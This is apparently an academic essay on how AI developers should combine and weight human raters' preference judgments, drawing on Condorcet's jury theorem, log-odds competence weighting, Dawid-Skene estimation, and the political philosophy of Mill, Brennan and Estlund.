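Coyne advises splitting judgments into separate questions and giving each its own raters, instructions and checks. A model's tone can follow the designers' preferences. Raters can supply evidence about community standards, such as whether it is offensive to repeat a popular song's offensive lyrics, and about facts, such as the correct dose of a medicine. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard settles the matter, he thinks raters can't supply evidence, so the choice is between extension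 and authority.

His example for authority is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but argues that refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. It would be better to split this example again. A representative panel could decide whether a model should volunteer political opinions, but if someone asks who won an election, a vote to withhold the answer doesn't make it less true or useful.

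Developers have reason to recruit specialists as raters, but the specialists' role should be limited to questions their expertise covers. A physician comparing two answers to a patient can judge the dose better than most people. But the answers may also differ in how bluntly they describe a risk, which patients know something about, and they may raise the question of whether a chatbot should give this advice at all, which is partly political. If the developer records only which answer the physician prefers, the physician influences all three judgments. Similarly, a programmer can check whether code runs but has no special standing on whether an assistant should help write surveillance software.

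For InstructGPT, OpenAI took a simpler approach and generally told raters to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked. In effect, raters gave themselves a weight of zero on those tasks. This depends on raters recognizing what they don't know, and if they all skip a question, the reward model gets no feedback from them on it.

Feedback collected in separate pipelines still has to train one model. Bai and colleagues collected judgments of helpfulness and harm separately, and found that reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both fixed this. The dataset behind most of their results had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm. They weighted every comparison equally, so when they trained on all the data, helpfulness had more than two thirds of the weight. The amount of each kind of data a developer happens to collect can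 therefore help determine how the model trades one value against another.

Coyne admits that his proposal leaves this tradeoff open. He replies that every pipeline with a single reward makes such a tradeoff anyway, and that developers can also ask whether extension, evidence or authority should settle it. This is a fair defence of his proposal against single-reward pipelines, but someone eventually has to choose without another pipeline to consult.

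### Whether an assigned role settles what is owed

The purpose of a rater's judgment affects who can complain when a developer ignores it. A rater hired to imitate the designers has no grounds to complain if she loses influence for doing it badly. An expert whose evidence is ignored usually has little complaint of her own, unless the developer excludes a whole group from judging matters of fact. That can be what philosophers call epistemic injustice, which is wronging people as knowers. When a developer removes representatives because of their opinions, it wrongs the people they represent.

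But the developer assigns these roles, and it can't cancel people's claim to a say by giving them a role without one. A government that renamed its elections "opinion polls" would still owe its citizens a vote. Likewise, if parents have a claim to help decide how a school's chatbot discusses religion, the developer doesn't meet that claim by hiring three theologians as experts.

Coyne argues that the more a high-impact decision needs democratic authorisation, the further it should move towards the authority role, and that seeking binding public input would be more responsible on politically controversial questions. But a developer can have good reason to do something that nobody is entitled to demand. Coyne's framework can show that a developer has chosen the wrong role for a question. Showing that particular people were owed a different role requires an argument that they have a right to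 be included, which the framework doesn't supply.

The person who assigns roles also decides what counts as a mistake. Barman, Lohse and de Regt ask how anyone can tell a mistaken rater from one whose values the developer hadn't considered. They doubt that a homogeneous group, such as IT experts in Silicon Valley, can imagine enough of the alternatives. They would have a diverse panel write the instructions and handle apparent rule-breaking. They also ask whether raters should have to meet minimum standards of competence and ethical outlook. They suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a boundary to keep racist and sexist values out of the instructions.

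Someone would have to choose that panel and decide how diverse it must be, as they acknowledge. It would still be an improvement, because a rater accused of error would at least get a hearing from someone other than the designers she disagreed with.

### Developers' property rights and consent

One argument Coyne offers for leaving decisions with developers is that the model belongs to them, and they have a reputation to protect and perhaps an interest in free speech. He thinks this supports extension fairly strongly for style and helpfulness, and slightly for everything else. He is mostly right about style. A company that gives its chatbot a dry tone no more wrongs anyone than a newspaper does with its house style.

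Helpfulness is a harder case for the argument from ownership. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a business using their model might want people to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which may not be what those people want. If ownership included a right to define "helpful", a developer could define it as whatever keeps users talking, and users would have no grounds for complaint. Ownership doesn't normally include that right. A landlord can choose the colour of the stairs but can't decide for the tenants that the stairs are safe. The argument is also weaker where people can't switch to another provider.

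Consent matters more, because on Coyne's account even a perfectly representative panel probably has no authority unless the designers agreed to it. He says this agreement is seldom explicit but can show in how a developer sets up the role and writes the instructions. One objection is that raters who answer to the developer can't have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and even let them supervise the government. The comparison holds only if the developer can't easily take the power back. Abolishing an agency often requires legislation, while a company can usually dissolve a panel whenever its managers choose.

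Requiring consent is partly right, since a hundred people drawn by lot don't acquire a right to run the local bakery because they resemble the town. But consent can at most explain who has authority now, not who should have it. When a state bars people from voting, their complaint is that they have no vote, so the state can't answer them by pointing that out. In the same way, a developer can't answer people who claim a say by pointing out that it never agreed to give them one. The developer's consent also binds only the developer. Users never agreed to the panel, so their reason to accept its decisions has to come from how its members were chosen.

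By this test, OpenAI's public-input exercise of 2025 gave participants no authority, since the company decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt. The exercise provided evidence about public opinion, which is fine unless a developer presents such an exercise as public control. Bai and colleagues suggested a more independent arrangement, which they called speculative. An outside organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise would compile the preference data, and its governance structure would include a wider set of people in its decisions. No developer could overrule its raters or dismiss them for disagreeing. The arrangement would still need a developer's consent, however, because the developer could decline to train on the data unless a law or contract obliged it to.

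## How weighting by competence works and when it improves accuracy

When a developer uses raters' judgments as evidence about a fact, it can ask which way of combining them is right most often. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied how often majority votes are right in 1785. Two centuries later, economists and political scientists worked out how much each vote should count when some voters judge better than others.

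### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem is about a group that chooses between two options by simple majority. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list its assumptions. Exactly one option is correct, and before anyone votes each is equally likely to be the correct one. Every member has the same probability p of choosing it. Members choose independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. If n is odd, the majority is then right with probability

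P(n) = Σ C(n, h) pʰ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed from h = (n + 1)/2 to h = n

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h members out of n. If p is above one half, this probability rises with n and approaches certainty. For example, if each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. If each is right 80% of the time, thirteen members are enough to pass 99%. If p is below one half, larger groups get closer to always being wrong.

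Raters differ in skill, but Grofman and colleagues report that the majority in a very large group is still almost certain to be right if the members' average accuracy is above one half. In a small group, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when the average is above one half. For example, if one member is always right and two are right 28% of the time, their average accuracy is 52%, but the majority is right only 48% of the time, because more than half the time both weak members are wrong and outvote the strong one. Groups are usually small in preference data, where a comparison gets a handful of judgments at most and often just one.

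### The log-odds rule

If raters are independent and the two options are equally likely at the start, the most accurate rule is a weighted vote in which rater i has the weight

wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

where pᵢ is the rater's competence. The standard sources for this rule are Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, although engineers had already used it in other contexts.

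With natural logarithms, a rater who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and one who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, more than five times as much. A rater who is right half the time has a weight of zero because their votes are no more informative than coin flips. A rater who is right only 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, so the developer should count their vote for the other side.

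The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. If a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A, that choice is nine times as likely when A is correct as when B is, so it multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine. A vote for B from a rater who is right 60% of the time divides the odds by 1.5. Because the raters are independent, the developer can multiply these factors together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights. If one option was more likely from the start, the developer also adds the logarithm of the initial odds in favour of A. If the total is positive, A is more likely to be correct. The rule picks the more likely option for every possible pattern of votes, so no other rule can be right more often.

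Shapley and Grofman find it surprising that a rater's best weight doesn't depend on who the other raters are or how many there are. In Feinberg's terms, which they don't use, the weight is noncomparative, but the rater's influence still depends on the other raters.

Weighting people unequally also violates what voting theorists call anonymity, the condition that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether this democratic norm should apply to training AI.

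### How much the weights help

Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five in which two experts are right 90% of the time and three other raters are right 60% of the time. Under the log-odds rule, the two experts decide whenever they agree, because their combined weight is 4.4 and the other three raters' is 1.2. When the experts disagree, their votes cancel and the majority of the other three decides. The experts are both right 81% of the time and disagree 18% of the time, and a majority of the three is right 64.8% of the time. The group's accuracy is therefore 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648, or 92.7%. One expert alone is right 90% of the time, and a simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time.

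If the group has only one expert and two raters at 60%, the expert's weight of 2.20 exceeds the others' combined 0.81. The weighted vote therefore always follows the expert, and the other two can't affect the result. Game theorists call such a member a dummy. It would take six raters at 60%, all voting against the expert, to change the result. Having six in the group would raise its accuracy from 90% to only 90.1%.

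| Accuracies of the raters | Simple majority | Best rater alone | Log-odds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 87.7% | 90% | 92.7% |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 79.2% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 | 67.3% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.65 | 71.9% | 70% | 71.9% |

The last two rows of the table, also Shapley and Grofman's groups, show how one person's skill can affect another's influence. When the weakest rater improves from 55% to 65%, the most accurate rule changes from following the best rater to simple majority. The rater at 60% goes from having no influence to having as much as anyone, even though their own accuracy hasn't changed.

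Developers don't need exact weights. In the group of five, weights of 0.47 for each expert and 0.02 for each of the others give the same decisions as 0.26 and 0.16, because the same combinations of raters win. But weights equal to the raters' accuracies work less well. The two experts then have a total weight of 1.8, and so do the other three, so the vote is tied when both experts disagree with all three others. If a coin toss settles these ties, accuracy is 90.2%, even though the experts are about 24 times as likely as the others to be right when the vote splits this way.

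Following the wrong rater lowers accuracy more than following the expert raises it. In the group of three with one expert, a developer who follows one of the weaker raters gets 60% accuracy, which is 19 points worse than a simple majority. Following the expert is only 11 points better than the majority. A developer who is less than 64% sure of having picked the expert should therefore count the three equally.

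Weights also matter less as groups grow. If 101 independent raters are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority is right about 98% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. Shapley and Grofman expect simple majority to be nearly optimal in many large groups. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) finds that, under certain assumptions about how skill varies, following the best member is far more likely than simple majority to be the optimal rule, especially in large panels. Both results can hold because a rule can be almost as accurate as the optimal one even if it is rarely optimal itself.

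### From a weighted vote to a reward

Raters who cannot change the verdict can still affect a reward model if the developer records the probability that the verdict is correct. Suppose the expert in the group of three chooses A and both colleagues choose B. The verdict is still A, but the odds in its favour are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or four to one, so the developer can record an 80% probability that A is correct. If all three choose A, the probability is 95%.

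Putting log-odds weights directly into the training loss doesn't give the same numbers. The reward model fits the weighted share of choices, which is 73% for A if only the expert chooses it and 100% if all three raters do. In the loss, a weight of two counts as two identical comparisons, whereas in the log-odds rule it measures the strength of the evidence. To train on what the votes imply about the facts, a developer should first calculate the probability that A is correct and use that as the label.

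### How developers can estimate competence

The most direct way to measure a rater's competence is a test with known answers. Even a fairly long test leaves a lot of uncertainty about the weight. A rater like Ana, with 40 right answers out of 50, could plausibly have a weight anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3. The formula also gives a rater with a perfect score infinite weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer, which turns 50 out of 50 into 51 out of 52 and gives a weight of 3.9.

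Someone also has to write the answer key, and a rater who shares that person's mistakes will score well. Developers sometimes use experts' judgments as the key. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) mentions a project by Menick and colleagues that used a "super group" of raters who agreed closely with experts.

Without a key, a developer can look at how often a rater agrees with the others. Let M be the probability that the majority of the rater's colleagues is right. On a question with two options, the rater agrees with them when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the rate of agreement is r = pM + (1 − p)(1 − M), which rearranges to

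r − ½ = (2M − 1)(p − ½)

For example, if the majority of the other raters is right 90% of the time and a rater agrees with it 74% of the time, the rater's accuracy is 80%. Grofman and colleagues compare this to marking a true-or-false exam without an answer key. They also say that r − ½ is itself a reasonable approximation to the best weight.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a more general method for medical records, where observers make errors and nobody has the true answer to check them against. Their model has a table of error rates for each rater, with the probability of each response given each true answer. It can therefore distinguish a rater who overlooks harmful answers from one who flags harmless ones. A typical version works as follows:

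1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these guesses to estimate the rater's error rates, and estimate how common each true answer is.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate, for every question, the probability of each possible true answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The data-labelling company Toloka documents its own version of the method in *DawidSkene*, where estimating the error rates is the M-step and recalculating the answers is the E-step. When there are two options and errors are equally likely in both directions, the E-step is again the log-odds rule.

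Suppose three raters are right 90%, 90% and 60% of the time on a long series of questions with two possible answers. The developer sees only that the first two agree 82% of the time and that each agrees with the third 58% of the time. Comparing everyone with the majority gives initial estimates of 91%, 91% and 67%. The estimate for the third rater is too high because that rater's own vote helps decide the majority. The next round gives the third rater's votes less weight, and the estimates become 90%, 90% and 61%. Further rounds move the estimates toward the true values.

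This works only if the raters' errors are independent and most of the raters are better than chance. The same pattern of agreement would fit accuracies of 10%, 10% and 40% if every answer taken to be true were reversed. The developer rules out that reversed solution by starting from the majority's answers.

### Raters who know different things

An overall accuracy score can hide which topics a rater is good at. Suppose one rater is right 95% of the time about code and 55% about medicine, another has the opposite strengths, and half the questions are on each topic. Both average 75%, so they get the same overall weight. When they disagree, the developer picks an answer at random, and overall accuracy is 75%. If the developer weights them separately for each topic, the specialist's answer is always used and accuracy is 95%.

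*Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) proposes to learn such divisions from the results of past decisions. Its method splits questions by their features and learns separately in each part how to use the experts' advice. But every split leaves less data in each part. If a developer divides a 50-question test into ten topics, each topic has five questions. A rater who gets four of the five right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 28% to 99%.

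Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, brought specialised raters into reinforcement learning from human feedback. They knew of no earlier work in this area on choosing which rater to ask. Their model adds one number, β, to the Bradley–Terry formula, so the probability that a rater prefers option A to option B is

σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the true reward, σ is the logistic function, and β is the rater's reliability on that comparison. If β is zero, the rater picks at random. If β is large, the rater nearly always picks the better option unless the two are very close. The model also fits the log-odds rule neatly. The logarithm of a rater's odds of being right is β times the size of the gap in reward. Since this gap is the same for everyone judging a given pair, each rater's best weight on that pair is proportional to β.

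Daniels-Koch and Freedman's experiment used four simulated raters, each most reliable in a different region of the task. A learning algorithm called PEBBLE used their feedback to learn to balance a pole on a cart and to make a two-legged figure walk. The experiment compared asking a random rater with always asking the one most reliable on the pair of behaviors being compared, and ran each version five times. Asking the most reliable rater raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 on the pole task and from 259 to 890 on the walking task.

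The walking result is clear, but the pole result is less clear because each method had only five runs and the standard deviation between runs was more than 330 for both.

They also tested which pairs to ask about. There may be no reliable rater for a pair that crosses two specialisms, so they tried choosing pairs of similar behaviours. On the pole task this lowered the average reward to 580, possibly because comparing similar behaviours gives the algorithm less information. When they also favoured pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, the average rose to 794. On the walking task all these methods did about equally well. A chatbot developer could face the same problem when one answer is better on the law and the other on medicine, since neither a lawyer nor a doctor could compare them reliably.

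The experiment shows what a developer could gain by knowing each rater's reliability, but the algorithm didn't have to estimate it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say that this information won't be available for real people, and that their first attempts to infer it suggested the problem is hard. The simulated raters also all wanted the same outcome, so the results can't show what happens when raters disagree about values.

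More recent work uses real people's judgments but doesn't quite measure competence. Driss and colleagues weighted comparisons instead of raters, so their results don't show how much a developer would gain by finding better raters. *Users as Annotators*, from 2025, estimates how attentive users are, but an attentive user can still wrongly believe a dose is safe. These studies support matching questions to specialists more strongly than giving each rater one overall competence weight.

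### Errors that raters share

The mathematics so far assumes that raters' errors are independent, which is probably its least realistic assumption. Raters can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that shared evidence, concepts or working conditions also make people's votes correlated. If all of a developer's raters read the same instructions and look up facts on the same website, an error in either can mislead them all.

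*Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how many independent judges a group is worth when its members estimate a quantity with equally large errors:

n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Here J is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. If ρ is 0.3, ten judges are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to only 3.3. The formula doesn't apply exactly to votes between two options, but the effect is similar.

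Even occasional copying can cancel the benefit of a large group. In an example from Grofman and colleagues, each person's own judgment is right 60% of the time, but each member of a large group has a 20% chance of copying one opinion leader instead. If the leader is right, about 68% of the group votes correctly. If the leader is wrong, about 48% does, because only the 80% who think for themselves can be right, and 60% of them are. The majority is therefore right only when the leader is, which is 60% of the time, however large the group.

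The encyclopedia describes a version of the jury theorem for questions that mislead almost everyone. Suppose that on one question in five, the wrong answer sounds more convincing than the right one. Raters answer 10% of these questions correctly and 90% of the others. A single rater is then right 74% of the time and a majority of three 78%, but adding more raters never raises the majority's accuracy above 80%. Giving more weight to raters with good overall scores won't help if the same questions mislead them too.

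Shapley and Grofman propose grouping raters whose errors are correlated. The developer finds the best rule within each group, estimates the group's accuracy, and gives the group a single log-odds weight. If 50 raters always copy the same website, they count as one source. For this to work, the developer has to know which raters make the same mistakes.

### Different values that look like incompetence

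Raters who share values can also disagree with the majority together, and an algorithm based on agreement will treat their disagreement as error. Suppose six of ten raters hold one view of what makes a good answer and four hold another. The two views lead to the same answer on 70% of questions and opposite answers on the other 30%. Each rater applies their own view correctly 90% of the time. Dawid and Skene's algorithm starts from the majority's answers, so it will take the larger group's view as the truth on nearly all the disputed questions.

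The algorithm will estimate the accuracy of each of the six at about 90%. Its estimate for each of the four will be about 66%, because they match the supposed truth 90% of the time on 70% of the questions and only 10% of the time on the rest. Their weight therefore falls from 2.2 to about 0.7 on every question, including those where they judge as well as anyone else.

If the two groups disagreed on everything, the four raters' estimated accuracy would be 10% and their weight would be −2.2. The algorithm would count their votes for the side they oppose, which is worse for them than if the developer had dropped them. The more consistently they objected, the higher the probability it would assign to the majority being right.

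The founding papers assume that the people choosing share a goal. Nitzan and Paroush consider people with identical objectives and different abilities. *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations* defines a correct choice as the option that best serves the experts' shared purpose. If raters have different purposes, neither account determines whose choice is correct.

Developers can look for warning signs in how often raters agree. If each of the four made independent mistakes 34% of the time, any two of them would agree on about 55% of questions. In the example they agree on 82%, which is too often for carelessness to explain. They might share a value or a misconception. The developer can't tell which from the ratings, and would have to ask the raters for their reasons before lowering their weights.

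### Questions without a correct answer

The log-odds rule's definition of competence applies only where an answer can be correct. Shapley and Grofman suggest that, where there is no independent standard, the correct choice can be the one that most of an infinitely large population would make. The rule can then be used, but competence now means matching the majority's choice. If the population splits 60 to 40, a rater in the minority who honestly reports their own preference is wrong by definition, but would be right if they predicted the majority's choice instead. This definition suits a developer who wants to forecast majority opinion and has told raters to do that, but it gives no reason to think the minority is mistaken about what it wants.

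Many comparisons in preference data mix different kinds of questions, as in Coyne's cases of unclear instructions. Elections have a similar problem, according to the encyclopedia, because it is often unclear whether voters should choose the candidate who best serves the public good or the one who best satisfies citizens' preferences. Competence weights make sense when the developer separately asks a question that has the same correct answer for everyone, such as which of two answers has fewer errors.

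When raters report what suits them, two people can give opposite answers and both be right. A beginner may need a long explanation of a tax form while an accountant needs two lines. Some raters judge their own needs more accurately than others, and a developer could give less weight to those whose choices change at random from day to day. But if the beginner and the accountant both report their needs accurately, the developer has no reason based on competence to give either one more weight.

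Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. According to the encyclopedia, a jury theorem doesn't require moral facts independent of what people think. A standard that a society has constructed for itself is enough, as long as it exists before the group votes. For example, if a community has already adopted a rule against publishing private addresses, some raters will be better than others at spotting violations, and a developer can give their judgments more weight. While the community is still deciding whether to adopt the rule, there is no such standard for measuring raters' competence.

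## Whether competence justifies greater influence

Giving better judges more weight can make a group right more often, but this doesn't mean that a developer owes anyone a larger say or may give anyone a smaller one. The nineteenth-century British philosopher John Stuart Mill tried to show that better judges have a claim to extra weight. The contemporary American philosopher Jason Brennan argues instead that people subject to a decision have a right to competent decision-makers, regardless of what the decision-makers themselves deserve.

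### Mill's plural votes

Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), wanted nearly every adult to have a vote and educated people to have several. His argument has four steps:

1. Some decisions concern several people jointly, and when those people disagree, somebody has to give way.
2. Some people judge such matters better than others, because they know more or have better characters.
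3. It is a greater injustice for the better judgment to give way to the worse than for the worse to give way to the better.
4. Better judges therefore have a claim to more weight.

Mill says that everyone with a direct interest in a decision has a claim to a voice, but that an equal voice is "a totally different proposition". He argues that people rightly feel insulted when they count for nothing, but that only a fool minds when someone who understands the subject better counts for more. A developer who agreed could give a rater with little competence a very small weight, but not zero, if the model also affects that rater.

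Mill's argument covers only joint concerns. When a matter affects only one person, he lets that person follow their own opinion, however much wiser others may be. The length of a chatbot's answers is a joint concern only while all users must share the same setting. Once each user can choose, having better judgment doesn't give anyone a claim to choose for others.

The weakest part of Mill's argument is the step from having a better opinion to having a claim to greater influence. People have good reason to take a wise neighbour's advice over a foolish one's, but they don't wrong the wise neighbour if they ignore it. Mill's best answer is that in a joint concern, the wiser person also suffers from other people's mistakes. In Feinberg's later terms, the wiser person's claim is comparative, because it depends on being wiser than the people they disagree with. This claim doesn't extend to most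 paid raters. A physician who compares answers about a disease she doesn't have may judge them well, but she isn't a party to the decision.

Mill also thought equal voting harmed citizens' minds by teaching them that the ignorant should have as much political power as the knowledgeable, so he would have kept plural voting even if equal suffrage turned out to work well. This argument hardly applies to the weights in a training loss, because the public never sees them.

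According to Miller's *Democracy and Morality*, Mill proposed in 1859 that lawyers, doctors and graduates should have five or six votes each and unskilled labourers one. Mill's later book gives no numbers but sets conditions. People with fewer votes must be able to understand why others have more. Wealth cannot justify extra votes, except as a temporary makeshift. Even the poorest person must be able to earn them by passing a voluntary examination. And people with extra votes must never outweigh everyone else combined, because Mill feared that the educated would then legislate for their own class, just as he feared labourers would for theirs.

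This cap on the privileged group's total is stricter than it looks. If privileged voters have six votes each and everyone else has one, they can outvote the rest as soon as they make up more than a seventh of the electorate. In the earlier group of two raters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time, the most accurate rule lets the two experts overrule the other three whenever the experts agree, which Mill's cap forbids. If equally competent raters have equal weights and experts never have less than the others, any weights that respect the cap lead to the same verdicts as a simple majority, and accuracy drops from 92.7% to 87.7%. In a large pool with few experts, the cap does not reduce accuracy. The log-odds weights for these two levels of skill are in a ratio of about 5.4 to 1, which stays within the cap as long as experts are less than about 16% of the raters.

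Whether the cap on competent raters' influence is worth having depends on the question. Pharmacists rating answers about doses have no class interest that would bias them, so capping their influence would only make the model worse. But well-paid graduates rating how a chatbot talks about rent control or strikes may share a class interest as well as an education, which is the danger Mill had in mind.

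Mill thought it impossible to tell which of two individuals is wiser, but possible to compare large groups with some accuracy. He therefore suggested occupation as a rough test, reasoning that an employer works with his head and a labourer mostly with his hands. When questions have an answer key, developers can test each rater directly instead of guessing from a job title. Questions of value have no such key, and developers who fall back on credentials there are using the part of Mill's scheme that is hardest to defend today. Miller recounts that earlier liberals reserved the vote for people with property, economic independence or education because they feared that workers would seize property. Private property survived after workers got the vote. This doesn't discredit every test of competence, but it is a reason to ask what the people setting a test are afraid of.

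Miller also notes that even John Rawls, the best-known defender of equal political liberty, allowed that plural voting may be perfectly just on assumptions like those a ship's passengers make about their captain. They let him steer because they believe he knows more than they do and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. The second assumption needs particular scrutiny with raters, because a skilled captain who wants to go to a different port from his passengers has no claim to steer.

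### Brennan's right to competent decisions

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, starts from criminal trials rather than from a claim that the wise are entitled to more influence. He imagines three juries. One ignores the evidence, one decides by wishful thinking and conspiracy theories, and one convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. He argues that in each case the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict and the state may not enforce it, even if it happens to be correct.

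He draws from these cases what he calls the competence principle. It is unjust to take someone's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, because of a decision by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body, or because of a decision that a competent body made badly. His argument about voting then goes like this:

1. The competence principle applies to any serious decision that some people force on others.
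2. Elections are such decisions, because voters choose the people who will use the state's power.
3. Many voters are ignorant, irrational or morally unreasonable about politics.
4. Universal suffrage therefore violates the rights of the people it governs, and a system that excluded incompetent voters would be less unjust.

This right is noncomparative, although Brennan doesn't use the term. A defendant with an ignorant jury has a complaint whether or not other defendants' juries were ignorant too. Brennan considers a jury that decides a series of trials well and one badly, and he thinks the state can't answer the person it convicted in the bad trial by pointing to the good ones.

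The right belongs to the patient who takes the medicine, not to the pharmacist who rates the answer about it, so the pharmacist can't waive it. The developer can respect the right without giving any rater more weight, for example by checking doses against a reliable database. On this argument, extra weight is only a way to give people other than the rater what they are due.

Brennan's argument needs care when applied to raters, because it relies on government decisions being both serious and inescapable. Users can escape most chatbot answers by closing the window, so the principle applies most directly where a public office uses a model to decide on benefits, or where a court or police force relies on one. But Brennan supports the principle with a more general idea, that it is wrong to expose people to undue risk. In his example, a physician asks a witchdoctor what to prescribe for bronchitis,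 and the witchdoctor reads the answer in floating alphabet soup. The physician does wrong even if the drug is the right one. Brennan says the power to force the patient to take it would make things worse, so the act is wrong even without force. A company that trains a medical chatbot on the guesses of bored, untrained raters acts much like that physician.

Brennan also argues for a threshold, whereas weighting by competence is a matter of degree. His principle disqualifies bad judges but doesn't give excellent judges more influence than adequate ones. A developer who wants graded weights needs a further premise, that people have a right to reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of error and not just to minimally competent raters. The idea of undue risk gives this premise some support, because skipping an easy precaution is negligent in most other settings.

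Graded weights can produce more accurate decisions than a competence threshold. In the group of five, suppose the developer drops the three raters who are right 60% of the time as incompetent. If a coin toss settles the two experts' disagreements, accuracy is 90%. That beats a simple majority of all five, but keeping the weaker raters with small weights gives 92.7%. A patient who cares only about the right dose should want the weaker raters kept. So a right to competent decisions can support including poor judges, as long as their errors are independent and the developer knows roughly how accurate they are.

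Brennan would probably resist this conclusion, because he wants individual voters to be competent, not only the electorate as a whole. He considers the objection that a crowd of mostly ignorant voters might still choose well if their errors cancel out, and replies that most theorists no longer think the models behind this claim fit real democracies. He adds that a vote is a share of power even when it changes nothing, and that discovering rabid racists on a jury would undermine its verdict even if the other jurors were reasonable. The racist juror suits his argument, but is a poor model for a rater who simply doesn't know much about drugs. We object to the racist partly because his way of judging wrongs the defendant, whereas a rater who is right 60% of the time, and is given correspondingly little weight, doesn't wrong anyone in that way.

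Competent people can still make bad decisions. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* argues against Brennan that restricting the vote can't guarantee a competent decision. It puts more of the burden on political parties, since voters can easily meet their obligation to be competent if every party on the ballot is sound. Similarly, a developer can filter out dangerous answers before any rater sees them, so that a mistaken choice between the two that remain does little harm. It can also give raters enough time and good reference material. When the answers are medical, this may help patients more than replacing a tired nurse with a tired physician as the rater.

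### Estlund's objections and Brennan's replies

David Estlund, an American philosopher, defends democracy in his book *Democratic Authority*. As Brennan presents him, he agrees that some political questions have correct answers, that some citizens know more of them than others, and that restricting the vote could improve decisions. But he denies that knowing more gives anyone the right to rule. People can always say to an expert, "You may know better, but who made you boss?" A nutritionist may know exactly what someone should eat but still has no right to impose the diet.

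The objection is serious for Mill, who moves directly from a person's better judgment to a claim to more power. Brennan replies that he never takes that step. He argues only that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses, which can be true even if expertise doesn't entitle anyone to be one.

This seems right as a reply to Estlund, but it gives a developer only part of an answer. If a developer drops 40 of 100 equally weighted raters, each remaining rater's share of the total weight rises from 1% to about 1.7%. Brennan can leave open whether anyone should be boss, but a developer has to train the model on somebody's judgments, so it needs a positive reason to rely on the remaining 60. If the question is whether a school's chatbot should discuss religion, the fact that the 60 are not incompetent is a weak reason to let them decide for the other 40.

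Estlund's question has little force where raters only supply evidence. A pharmacist who reports that a dose is too high is not giving orders, because the developer decides what to do with the report and is responsible for the decision. Coyne accepts that a developer may even exclude people without the relevant expertise in such cases, but not when raters act as an authority.

Estlund also objects to the tests. He holds that any basis for distributing political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view, roughly those of everyone whose objections deserve an answer, though he doesn't say exactly who that includes. Reasonable people can agree that some voters are incompetent and still disagree about where to draw the line. Brennan gives the example of Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates except that her clever, reasonable sister supports one of them. Sally may be a competent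 voter, but she would fail an exam. Whoever writes the exam must also decide which knowledge matters. A test of economics excludes someone who reasonably believes that civil liberties matter far more than growth in this election.

Both problems arise with raters. A rater who always calls a pharmacist friend when unsure will do badly on a closed-book test but well at the job. And a test with 40 questions about drug interactions and 10 about how to break bad news reflects a view of what makes a good medical answer that patients might not share. *Against Democracy Epistocracy* makes the related complaint that Brennan hasn't shown today's voters to be incompetent in the way relevant to excluding them, and that his remedy has the same injustices he finds in democracy.

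Educated people may also have hidden biases that cancel the benefits of their education. Estlund aimed this "demographic objection" at Mill's plural voting, and Brennan restates it for voter exams. Showing that the people who pass know more would not be enough, because they might share prejudices that the exam doesn't measure. Estlund thinks the objection holds without proof that such biases exist, as long as a reasonable person could worry about them and nobody can prove the worry groundless.

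A developer could miss such a bias by relying on an overall score. Suppose credentialed raters are right 90% of the time on most questions, but only 30% of the time on the one question in ten that concerns people with little schooling. Other raters are right 75% of the time on everything. The credentialed raters average 84%, so an overall score would give them more weight everywhere, including on the questions where they do worse than the other raters. Scoring those questions separately would reveal the problem, but only someone who doesn't share the bias would think to do it.

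Brennan grants all these objections for the sake of argument, although he thinks they can be overcome. He mainly replies that restricting the vote would be the lesser injustice. Most democracies already exclude citizens under 18, and a reasonable person could also reject that line, since some 17-year-olds are more competent than many adults. He argues that a good exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of juries known to be incompetent. He answers the demographic objection with the same comparison to a voting age. Adults might be biased against children too, for example by leaving them large public debts, and few people think this makes a voting age intolerable.

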